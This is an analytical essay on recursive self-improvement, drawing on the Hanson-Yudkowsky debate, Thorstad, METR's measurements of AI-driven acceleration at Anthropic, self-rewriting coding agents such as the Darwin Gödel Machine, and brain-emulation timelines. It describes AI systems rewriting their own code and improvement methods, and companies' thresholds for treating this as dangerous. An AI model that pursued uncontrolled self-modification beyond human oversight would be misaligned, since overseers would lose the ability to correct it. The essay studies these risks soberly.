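Slow experiments can lower r even if the improver keeps getting much better. Suppose a research cycle takes ten days, with five for thinking and programming and five for waiting while an experiment runs. If every round of self-improvement doubles the speed of the thinking and programming, the cycle shrinks to 7.5 days, then 6.25, then about 5.6. Each saving is half the one before, so r is 0.5. However intelligent the AI becomes, it can't shorten the cycle to less than five days unless it finds a way to learn from shorter experiments.

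### Yudkowsky and Hanson on who gets ahead

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their 2008 exchange about whether one self-improving system could leave the rest of the world behind. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools help improve one another. The company keeps its improvements to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He thought such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in history had changed the growth rate of the world economy.

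Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team presented the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to the public in 1968. Engelbart planned to build computer tools that would help the team build better tools. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools, and the team broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that effective tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

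Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's project lacked "recursivity", which is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. A mouse saves time on some tasks, but people still have to think with the same brains. If a team spends a fifth of its time on work that a tool can speed up, even a tool that cut that time to zero would make the team only 25% faster. An AI that improved its own reasoning might speed up all of its work, including the search for its next improvement.

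Hanson expected very fast growth from brain emulations, but across a whole economy rather than in one runaway project. He listed conditions that keep any one competitor from getting far ahead, including information leaks, shared standards and dependence on one another's products. He attributed the relatively even spread of farming and industry mainly to leaks. Emulations seem to meet these conditions, since a firm running them would still buy its chips and electricity from others, and a stolen copy would work as well as the original. If Hanson is right, r could be above 1 for the economy even if it is below 1 for every system in it.

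The best answer to Hanson's point about communities is that a large one may now fit inside a single company. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform for research and engineering. These agents are presumably copies of a few models, so they may produce less variety than 30,000 people would.

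His point about leaks has held up better. When METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently thinks its rivals could use what it has learned, so its lead depends partly on keeping secrets.

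### Thorstad's objections to an intelligence explosion

Thorstad argues against a stronger claim, the "singularity hypothesis", which holds that self-improving AI will accelerate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one of Bostrom's models, for example, intelligence grows a thousandfold in about 18 months. Thorstad says such an unusual claim needs very strong evidence and that several obstacles make it less likely. Good ideas get scarcer, and a single slow step can hold up the whole process. Physical limits matter too, since the smallest transistors are already only about ten atoms wide.

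He also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

Thorstad then examines two defences of the hypothesis. One comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to the computer. Thorstad replies that one example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, can't show that returns stay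 high over many rounds of improvement. He also doubts that the difference was small.

Bostrom's defence is that once the first brain emulation worked, its builders could simplify its neurons to make it run faster, or scan other people to get a wider range of minds. Thorstad accepts that these early gains might come quickly but sees no reason to think they would continue. He adds that Bostrom himself expected diminishing returns to set in soon.

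Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to keep chips improving at the same rate rose eighteenfold. Bostrom also reasoned that further improvement must be getting easier if computers double in power every 18 months with constant effort, but the effort was not constant over this period.

This eighteenfold rise also supports a strong reply to Thorstad. If transistor counts doubled every two years over that period, they grew by a factor of about three million. Suppose the chip researchers had been programs running on those chips, and their numbers had grown by only a hundredth of that factor. There would have been 30,000 times as many researchers by the end, when 18 times as many were enough to offset the harder problems. None of them would have had to become more intelligent, so Thorstad's point about intelligence and resources would not apply. But the programs would still have had to wait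 for factories and experiments.

Some of his evidence also depends on the scale used to measure progress. In chess, every extra 400 Elo rating points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in those odds.

Thorstad challenged his opponents to name a plausible measure on which AI was improving exponentially, and METR's time horizon is now a reasonable candidate. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that this horizon rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. The growth doesn't show that AI was improving itself, because computing power also grew exponentially over the same years.

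Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder a process that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. His objections therefore count mainly against an intelligence explosion. A system could redesign itself several times, and so qualify as a seed AI, before any of these obstacles stopped it.

### A fair comparison of two improvers

Suppose the emulated scientists have edited themselves, and someone wants to know whether the edits made them better at improving minds. A sound comparison would have six steps:

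1. Restore the original scientists from their saved state and keep the edited ones as a separate group.
2. Give both groups the same system to improve, such as an emulation of somebody else.
3. Allow both groups the same computing power and the same amount of time.
4. Score the results on tasks that neither group has seen.
5. Record everything that people contribute, or keep people out altogether.
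6. Repeat the comparison often enough to rule out luck, and then run it again with the next edited version.

If the original group raises the emulation's score from 40% to 46%, and the edited group raises it from 40% to 49%, the edited group is 1.5 times as good an improver by that measure. If the next version of the group also raises the score by 9 points, the edits have stopped making the scientists better improvers, even if they still make the scientists better at something else.

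Leaving out any of these controls can produce a false result.

| What is missing | How the result misleads |
|---|---|
| The same starting system | The newer version works on a system whose easy improvements have gone, so it may look worse than the old one when it is better |
| Equal computing power | A version that runs twice as many experiments may find more improvements without being a better improver |
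| Unseen tasks | The system may have memorised the answers or adapted itself to one test |
| A count of human contributions | The system gets credit for ideas that came from its engineers |
| Repeated runs | A lucky version looks like a better one |

Luck is a particular problem when a program makes many versions and reports the best. Suppose 80 agents take a test of 60 questions, and each agent has a 20% chance of getting each question right. The best of them will probably score about 33%. Someone who compared that score with the original 20% would see a large improvement where there was none. On a second test with new questions, the winner would score about 20%.

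### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

No brain simulation has been through a comparison of this kind, but some coding agents have been through nearly the same one. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with one simple agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the program picked an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent studied the record of its own attempts at the test, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The resulting agent joined the archive if it ran and could still edit code.

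The self-improving version's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of programming problems from real software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of problems in several programming languages. A fixed improver might have achieved the same gains without compounding, so the team also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes. The self-improving version did significantly better, which is good evidence that the improved agents had also become better at making improvements.

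The evidence applies only to the parts of the system that the agents could edit. The language models inside the agents and the program that chose which agents to modify never changed. The team also assumed that an agent that gets better at coding gets better at rewriting itself. This is reasonable for coding, but getting better at a skill such as writing poetry would not make an agent better at rewriting its own code.

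The Darwin Gödel Machine was also limited by a fixed, handwritten procedure that produced the instructions for each self-modification. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this procedure editable too. The resulting system's gains on coding were similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's. It also improved at reviewing papers and designing rewards for training robots, where the earlier system struggled unless people adapted it. Its changes to itself included adding a lasting memory and a way to track its own performance.

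The team then tested improvers that had developed in those two fields on a new task, improving agents that grade solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems. The improvers still worked well. When the team transferred the parts separately, nearly all of the benefit came from the improver and hardly any from the part that performs tasks. This is the best evidence so far that such a system can improve its own method of improvement. However, the language models, tasks and scoring were all fixed, and the team says the results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

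*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes other successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by scoring an agent's "clade", which is the agent and all its descendants. This score comes closer to measuring compounding than the agent's own results do, because a mediocre agent may have excellent descendants. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while solving a problem.

### Is AI speeding up Anthropic's research?

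Giving an agent a better memory is much easier than finding a better way to train the model inside it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. AI may still speed up the people who invent training methods, and most of the recent evidence for this comes from Anthropic.

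Anthropic stated in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out an index of AI's share of research work. By that index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" work when it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, according to the definition quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that the field has no standard method for measuring this and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky.

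Both figures describe who does the work, not how much faster it gets done. METR (2026) considered two explanations that would both fit an eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic. Coding may have become at least 23 times faster, with researchers spending the time they save on other bottlenecks. Or coding may have sped up much less, but the extra code is very valuable.

Choosing what to do next may be a more central part of research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment in which Claude chose the next step at difficult moments in real research sessions. Its choice matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

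METR's 11-week investigation looked at the results instead. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, based on the company's own index of test scores. The true figure is probably between 1.5 and 2.8. METR's overall estimate is that the pace doubled, though it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

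Such a jump can have other causes. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an earlier rise in Anthropic's scores may have come from the company catching up with rivals or from an unusually large increase in its training compute. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the later acceleration. This is also evidence against Whitfill and colleagues' model, in which progress speeds up only if growth in computing power does, but it covers only one company over one year.

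Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though this estimate is very uncertain. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace. METR also warns that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison years.

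In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model gave a much higher figure, saying it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and individual productivity is not the same as the company's. In an earlier review, METR (2026) criticised a similar survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions.

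Such claims are also hard to interpret. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests defining a fourfold gain to mean that the company would be just as well off without AI if every technical employee did four hours' work in each hour. Very few people answering a quick poll are likely to have made that comparison.

Improvements compound only if each better model speeds up progress again, so even a real doubling of speed may be a one-time gain. Suppose a company used to gain 10 points a year and AI help raises this to 20. If it then gains 20 points every year, r is 1 and the speed has jumped only once. With compounding, the yearly gain would keep rising, to 25 points and then 31, for example. There are some signs of this at Anthropic, where METR found that AI's contribution had grown over time. METR also saw no major bottleneck that would prevent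 further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times and it is not confident in that conclusion.

The most helpful test would compare old and new improvers. Anthropic could give similar research teams the same computing power, let some use the newest model and others last year's, and measure what each team achieves after a few months. If the teams with the newest model made much more progress, the model would have become better at helping to improve AI. Counting the people's contributions would still matter, because METR found that most of the speed-up comes from AI assisting researchers rather than working alone. The improving system is a company of people and models, including Claude.

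### When companies count self-improvement as dangerous

AI companies have set thresholds for treating AI-driven research as a serious risk. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has one for "dramatic acceleration". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August the company judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR, which saw the public and private versions of that assessment, thought the public one understated the acceleration.

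After METR published its findings in November, one of its researchers, Ajeya Cotra, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold. The blogger thezvi quotes the remark in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and argues that fully recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. That forecast extrapolates a trend that METR considers very uncertain. According to ETV Bharat, McCandlish accepted many of METR's conclusions and promised a report on where the company stands against its policy.

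The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set its highest threshold for self-improvement partly by speed. To meet it, AI would have to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keep this up for several months. METR's estimate for Anthropic is far below that pace.

A threshold based on speed needs a clear unit of progress. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) uses "effective compute", meaning how much more computing power developers would have needed to build an equally capable model without better algorithms. Its forecasters estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Growth in effective compute is easier to check than whether research has accelerated "dramatically".

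The speed of a company's progress doesn't show whether it has built a seed AI. A company could cross any of these thresholds by giving its researchers excellent assistants that never change themselves. A small system that had begun to redesign itself could also stay below all of them for years, if its gains were too small to affect the company's overall pace. It is still sensible for a company to track speed, because fast progress leaves less time to make each model safe, whether people or AI systems are responsible for it.

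## Whether partial knowledge of the brain could lead to self-improving AI

A brain model that fails all five tests could still help people build a different system that passes them. For example, its makers might discover how the cortex selects which synapses to change, and other engineers could use that method in an AI that copied nothing else from the brain. If the method was the last thing AI lacked for general competence, that AI might then learn to redesign itself without further help from neuroscience.

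### Bostrom's worry about half-finished emulations

In an article for The Conversation, Bostrom predicted that research on whole brain emulation would "spill over into neuromorphic AI" before it produced even a crude, distorted copy of a human mind. Neuromorphic AI may require only a few principles, and scientists already know some of them: the brain is a neural network, it learns from reward, and it handles perception in a hierarchy of stages. Bostrom thought a few more discoveries might let somebody build a working AI without getting the biology right.

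This troubled him because the builders could succeed without fully understanding what they had built, just as a student can pass an exam by copying from a classmate. He wanted whoever builds the first seed AI to understand it well enough to prove theorems about how it will behave as its intelligence grows. He objected to methods that rely on brute computing power for the same reason.

### Eth's comparison of three routes

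Eth builds on this worry to rank the three routes to AGI by safety. Borrowing from the brain makes a system messier than one built from scratch, which makes it harder for its builders to give it the values they want. Copying a whole person is messier still, but the person's values come with the copy. Eth argues that safety therefore follows a J-shaped curve as systems come to resemble a brain more closely. It falls at first, is lowest for neuromorphic AI, and then climbs steeply as the copy nears completion.

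For example, a faithful emulation of a nurse would presumably care about patients, as the nurse does. An AI that copied only the learning method of the nurse's cortex might learn just as much medicine but have no reason to care about anyone.

Eth adds that psychiatrists could examine an emulation for antisocial tendencies, and that the messiness of its brain would slow any self-improvement. Emulations of intelligent and ethical people could then help design a safe AGI from scratch.

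Bostrom was less sure that emulation should come first. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a guide to a later chapter of his book, he pointed out that nobody knows how modified emulations would behave, and that human nature may be a poor template. An emulation might also be accurate enough to do profitable work but not to keep the original person's values. If emulations came first, people would probably still face a second transition, to more powerful AI.

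Both ends of Eth's curve look less safe today. At one end, language models draw little on neuroscience, but they are not cleanly structured programs, and their developers can explain only part of how they work. At the other end, the 2026 memo on emulation argues that developers can see much more of what happens inside a language model than inside a person, and that even a perfect emulation might not stay trustworthy in its strange circumstances.

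Eth's practical conclusion was that scientists should hurry to develop the tiny neural probes that emulation probably needs. Neuromorphic AI may not need them, so probes would help emulation more. But they would also help neuromorphic AI to overtake AI built from scratch, and the net effect depends on how close the races are. Suppose probes brought neuromorphic AI forward by three years and emulation by six:

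| Arrival dates without probes (invented) | First without probes | First with probes |
|---|---|---|
| Neuromorphic 2045, emulation 2047, from scratch 2060 | Neuromorphic | Emulation, 2041 |
| From scratch 2035, neuromorphic 2045, emulation 2047 | From scratch | From scratch |
| From scratch 2043, neuromorphic 2045, emulation 2055 | From scratch | Neuromorphic, 2042 |

In the last row, probes produce the outcome Eth most wants to avoid. Eth thinks this is unlikely because neuromorphic AI and emulation need similar technology and should arrive at about the same time. That assumption fits badly with Eth's claim that neuromorphic AI can work without much of the detail emulation requires.

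### Between 5% and 95% of an emulation

An online essay argues more broadly that solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the emulation problem would be harmful. The author thinks a finished human emulation would be extremely helpful, since it could make itself more intelligent and then protect people from dangerous AI, but that a project is much more likely to stop partway.

The argument is that an emulation needs many parts, including models of many types of cell, chemical signals and learning rules. Scientists will solve the easier parts first, and often only roughly. Some of those parts will help explain why brains are intelligent, and the AI industry, which is good at turning such ideas into products, will adopt them. The parts that make people humane may not be ready by then. The research could therefore make AI more capable long before it produces an emulation that anyone should trust.

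Using machine learning to fill the gaps would make this worse, in the author's view, because it is easier to train a replacement part to be useful than to make it work as the human part does. The result might behave just like a person for 30 seconds, then drift away from human behavior as its non-human learning rules took effect.

A project might try to avoid the danger by building an emulation that cannot learn. But the emulation could not form lasting memories or new concepts, and the author guesses that it would be about as useful as existing language models. A project might also try to keep its discoveries secret, but the author doubts that such a large one could.

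The figures of 5% and 95% are not measurements, and the author admits that he or she formed these views recently and is not an expert in neuroscience. The argument is also hard to test. The author accepts that AI has taken little from neuroscience so far, but says this is because neuroscience hasn't progressed very far. If so, the lack of spillover counts against the argument only once emulation research has passed the first 5%, and nobody knows how to tell when that happens.

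### Which technology arrives last

In an Overcoming Bias post responding to IBM's 2009 simulation, Hanson divided emulation into three technologies and said he thought the danger depended on the order in which people developed them.

| Last to arrive | What Hanson expected |
|---|---|
| Computing power | The first emulations are expensive, and they take over jobs slowly as costs fall |
| Brain scanning | Change is fairly gradual, but a surprise investment could speed it up, and copies of the first few people scanned might fill most jobs |
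| Cell models | A burst of insight makes emulation possible without warning, and one team may gain a large economic or military lead |

If cell models come last, the computers and scans they need will already exist, so a single discovery could set off the whole change. Hanson therefore called IBM's result bad news. He complained that DARPA, the US military's research agency, was funding exactly the wrong work: brain-like hardware.

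A commenter on *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* gave another reason to expect a jump. Most technology improves in small steps because people have to design it, whereas emulation would copy a finished design from nature. Emulation would be like breaking into a vault of an advanced civilisation's machines, where years of progress in picking locks would yield nothing until the door opened.

In a separate online discussion, one participant replied that simulating cells would bring very gradual change, and that starting early would reduce any remaining risk of a jump. Hanson would probably agree with the second point, since early work on cells makes it less likely that cell models come last. Another participant objected that gradual change could still be dangerous if each step gave people a more powerful AI that they couldn't control. The first participant also argued that people need this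 kind of biology for safety, because an AI meant to avoid causing suffering must be able to recognise it, and nobody can yet define suffering in terms of what cells do.

So far, the technologies are arriving in the order Hanson liked least. Supercomputers have already run networks with 86 billion neurons. Carboncopies calls recent advances in scanning the brain's structure extraordinary, but says high-resolution recording from living brains remains difficult. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, which announces a long survey of the field, reports a widening gap between the wiring scientists can map and the activity they can record.

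However, the missing piece may come from slow data collection rather than a sudden insight. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the same survey, a shortage of good experimental data is the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. If cell models depend on years of measurement, outsiders should be able to anticipate them.

### What a wiring map gives away

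Some kinds of partial knowledge may do more for safety than for capability. Byrnes (2023) argues this about connectomes in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*. He would like scientists to work out how instincts, which he places in the hypothalamus and brainstem, work before they work out how the cortex learns. Otherwise, developers may have a learning algorithm capable of AGI without knowing how to make it feel compassion.

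Byrnes expects maps to help mainly with the instincts. Much of the hypothalamus consists of small circuits that each do a particular job, so their wiring is what researchers need to see. In the cortex, a map mostly records what the animal has learned and gives only indirect evidence of how the animal learned it.

The tone-and-light network shows the difference. A map of it might record a strength of 0.59 for the tone's synapse. Four pairings with food produce that value if each closes 20% of the gap between the strength and 1, but so do two pairings if each closes 36%. Someone with only the map could not tell which rule the network used, and an AI developer would want the rule.

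Other measurements can fill in what the map leaves out, as in the electric-fish study that Januszewski and Jain describe. Even a map that shows little about learning may become much more informative when combined with recordings.

*Mapping the Brain for Alignment* shows how hard it is to separate the two uses. In it, Marblestone and Payne ask the US government for $150 million over five years to map the brains of a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. Prairie voles form lasting pairs and naked mole-rats live in unusually cooperative colonies, so a comparison might show which reward circuits make an animal sociable. AI developers could then try to design similar rewards. But Marblestone and Payne also promise a wiring template for energy-efficient neuromorphic chips, and their plan ends with a workshop on therapies and brain-inspired spin-offs. Anyone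 could use the published maps for either purpose. Payne also runs E11 Bio, a non-profit that develops the mapping method the plan relies on, so the proposal isn't a disinterested assessment of that method.

Byrnes doesn't expect connectomes to put emulation ahead of brain-like AGI, because anyone who understands the brain well enough to emulate it can also build such an AGI, and somebody would probably do that first. He hopes only that a complete human map, if ready in time, would narrow the gap. In 2023 he wrote that he was "not crazy to hope" for maps of whole primate brains in the 2020s and of human brains in the 2030s. A software engineer at a Princeton laboratory that maps fly brains replied that even a mouse map within about ten years was somewhat optimistic, and by 2026 nobody had completed one.

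### The timetable for maps and emulations

*Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) reports a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, of what a complete map of a mouse brain would require. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and keep 20 electron microscopes running for about five years. Paying people to check the traced neurons would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, and the whole project might take 17 years. Schons now sees a way to do it in about five years for $100 million.

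Three inventions account for the difference. Expansion microscopy swells brain tissue to twenty times its size, so that ordinary light microscopes can show the connections. E11 Bio labels each neuron with its own combination of proteins, so it appears in a distinct colour. Google's PATHFINDER, an AI program that traces neurons, reduces human checking about 80-fold.

An 80-fold reduction would cut Wellcome's figure for the cost of checking to between $90 million and $260 million. That could still use up the entire $100 million, so Schons's estimate also depends on the coloured labels, or better software, removing most of the remaining checking. Later in the same essay, Schons estimates that the first mouse map would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, which seems easier to defend.

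A map would still not be a working emulation. Schons gives rough dates for those too, on the condition that the earlier steps succeed:

| First convincing emulation | When | Cost | How far off the estimate could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or young fish | In 3 to 8 years | About $100 million | Not stated |
| Mouse | 2030s | About $1 billion | 10 years later, at 10 times the cost |
| Human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars | 20 to 50 years later |

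The human emulation in the last row would be generic. It would be built from many people's data and would have nobody's memories. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation.

Forecast timelines for AI are much shorter. The 2026 memo forecasts AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten, and the blogger thezvi thinks fully recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. On any of these forecasts, a human emulation is likely to come too late to be the first seed AI. *Superintelligence 27* lists several conditions that would favour promoting emulation, and one of them, that emulations and AI are expected to arrive at about the same time, doesn't seem to hold.

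Partial knowledge of the brain could still arrive in time. If the memo is right, a map of the mouse brain and a working emulation of a fly or fish brain might appear in the same years as AGI or a little before it, but if thezvi is right, even these will come too late.

The dates also complicate Hanson's ranking. If the price of computing halved every three years, the memo's estimated 40- to 200-fold cost gap between emulated and human workers would close between about 2042 and 2049, near Schons's date for the first human emulation. Cell models might then come last by only a small margin, or computing power might come last, in which case the first emulations would be too expensive to spread quickly.

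AI is already speeding up brain mapping. International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* describes one model that repaired the seams between slices of the male fly's brain and another that followed each neuron from slice to slice. Jain and Lichtman (2026) expect AI to drive much of the field's further progress. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) covers a newly funded project to make the methods behind the fly maps more widely available.

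Schons doubts that AI will shorten the whole schedule as much as it has shortened the tracing, because much of the work is handling tissue, which can go only as fast as the chemistry allows. The memo's author similarly thinks that after AGI, even with superintelligent help, a human emulation would probably take a year or more. Laboratory neurons need months to mature, and a cautious team would test its methods on mice before destroying a human brain to scan it.

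### How much AI owes to neuroscience

Bostrom's argument and the 5%-to-95% argument both assume that discoveries about the brain will make AI more capable. The 2026 memo checks this assumption against the history of deep learning, using a list of 20 important ideas that its author compiled with help from Anthropic's Claude.

| Influence of neuroscience | Number of ideas | Examples |
|---|---|---|
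| Strong | 2 | The neural network itself, and convolutional networks for images |
| Weak | 5 | Attention, and learning from the difference between successive predictions |
| None | 13 | Backpropagation, the transformer, training on human feedback |

All seven ideas dated 2015 or later are in the bottom row. The author estimates that neuroscience contributed about 20%, counted generously, over the field's whole history, closer to 5% over the past 15 years, and almost nothing in the last five.

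The first idea on the list matters more than a simple count suggests, because most of the others are ways of improving neural networks and would be pointless without them. But it was a very poor description of a brain. In Quanta Magazine, the science historian Matthew Cobb calls McCulloch and Pitts's original scheme "complete rubbish" as an account of how nervous systems are wired. So the most valuable idea AI took from neuroscience was rough and largely mistaken. Bostrom was right that builders can succeed with very partial knowledge of the brain, but the same history suggests that more accurate knowledge may not help them much.

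The memo's average estimate is that neuroscience will supply 3% of future AI progress, though its author considers zero the most likely figure. This affects whether AI and neuroscience could form a self-improving loop, each speeding up the other. If the 3% estimate is right, doubling the pace of neuroscience would make AI progress only about 3% faster, so the loop would be far too weak to sustain itself.

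By the same reasoning, an extra $100 million for emulation research would bring AGI forward by about a day, or by four days on the highest estimate. These are averages, and a 1-in-1,800 chance of a five-year jump also averages out to one day. The author considers a case like this, in which deep learning stalls and neuroscience provides the insight needed to continue, and guesses that there is a 20% chance per decade of a discovery that saves five years. That would save an average of one year in ten, about three times the ordinary estimate, and the author thinks this figure is generous.

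Some investors are betting on such a discovery. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) reports that the company is now worth $2.5 billion and that about a fifth of the new money came from Bezos, the founder of Amazon. Slashdot's *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain's 'Core Algorithm'*, which summarises a *Wired* article, says that Flourish wants to find that algorithm and use it to build AI that learns continuously on very little power. This is still only an aim, but the reported $500 million is more than ten times the memo's estimate of the world's annual spending on emulation.

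Flourish is good evidence for part of Bostrom's argument, because it shows that people with money want neuromorphic AI and will use whatever neuroscience can offer. It also weakens the case for holding back emulation research in particular, since a company that studies the brain to build AI doesn't have to wait for ideas from an emulation project.

### What AI researchers expected

AI researchers once disagreed sharply about emulation. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked four groups which research approaches might contribute most to a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Among people from two conferences on AGI and its risks, 46% chose emulation, while none of the most-cited authors in AI did.

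The survey dates from 2012 and 2013, before most of the progress in deep learning. Only 29 of the 100 most-cited authors replied. If one in ten such authors had favoured emulation, a random sample of 29 would have included none of them about 5% of the time, so support in that group was probably low, but not necessarily zero. The 46% comes from 72 people at conferences in Oxford that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted, where enthusiasm for emulation may have been unusually high. People could also pick several answers, so those who chose emulation did not necessarily prefer it to everything else.

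Another answer, algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience, is closer to neuromorphic AI. Across all four groups, 42% chose it, against 29% for emulation, and the groups did not differ significantly on it. Even researchers with no interest in copying a brain often expected to learn something from one. Müller and Bostrom posted the paper online again in August 2025, but the answers date from 2012 and 2013, so they don't show what researchers think now.

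### Emulation as a hedge

Brain research could matter much more if current AI methods stopped working. *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI* (Koene, 2024) starts from the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that AI companies can't keep increasing their computing power at the current rate, because few organisations could ever pay for a computing cluster that costs more than about a trillion dollars. He adds that specialised chips and the easiest improvements in algorithms bring one-time gains. If all this fails to produce AGI by the early 2030s, progress may become very slow.

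Koene concludes that AGI would then depend on new ideas, which might have to come from the brain, and that anyone who wants to be prepared should work on emulation now. He thinks ordinary neuroscience won't be enough because it tends to study one region at a time, and human abilities may come from several regions using different methods together. He also wants researchers to emulate real circuits from detailed scans, so that they can follow a single thought from start to finish and test their theory of it.

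The present methods haven't stalled. METR's best estimate is that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed since October 2025, so the stall Koene wants to insure against looks less likely than when he wrote. A hedge can still be worth funding when the risk is small, and this one costs little compared with what companies spend on AI.

If scaling fails and the brain contains the missing idea, a half-finished emulation project could help AI developers make progress again. Koene counts this as the benefit of the research, while the online essay treats it as the harm. More evidence about brains won't settle this disagreement, because it is about whether people should want AGI to arrive sooner.
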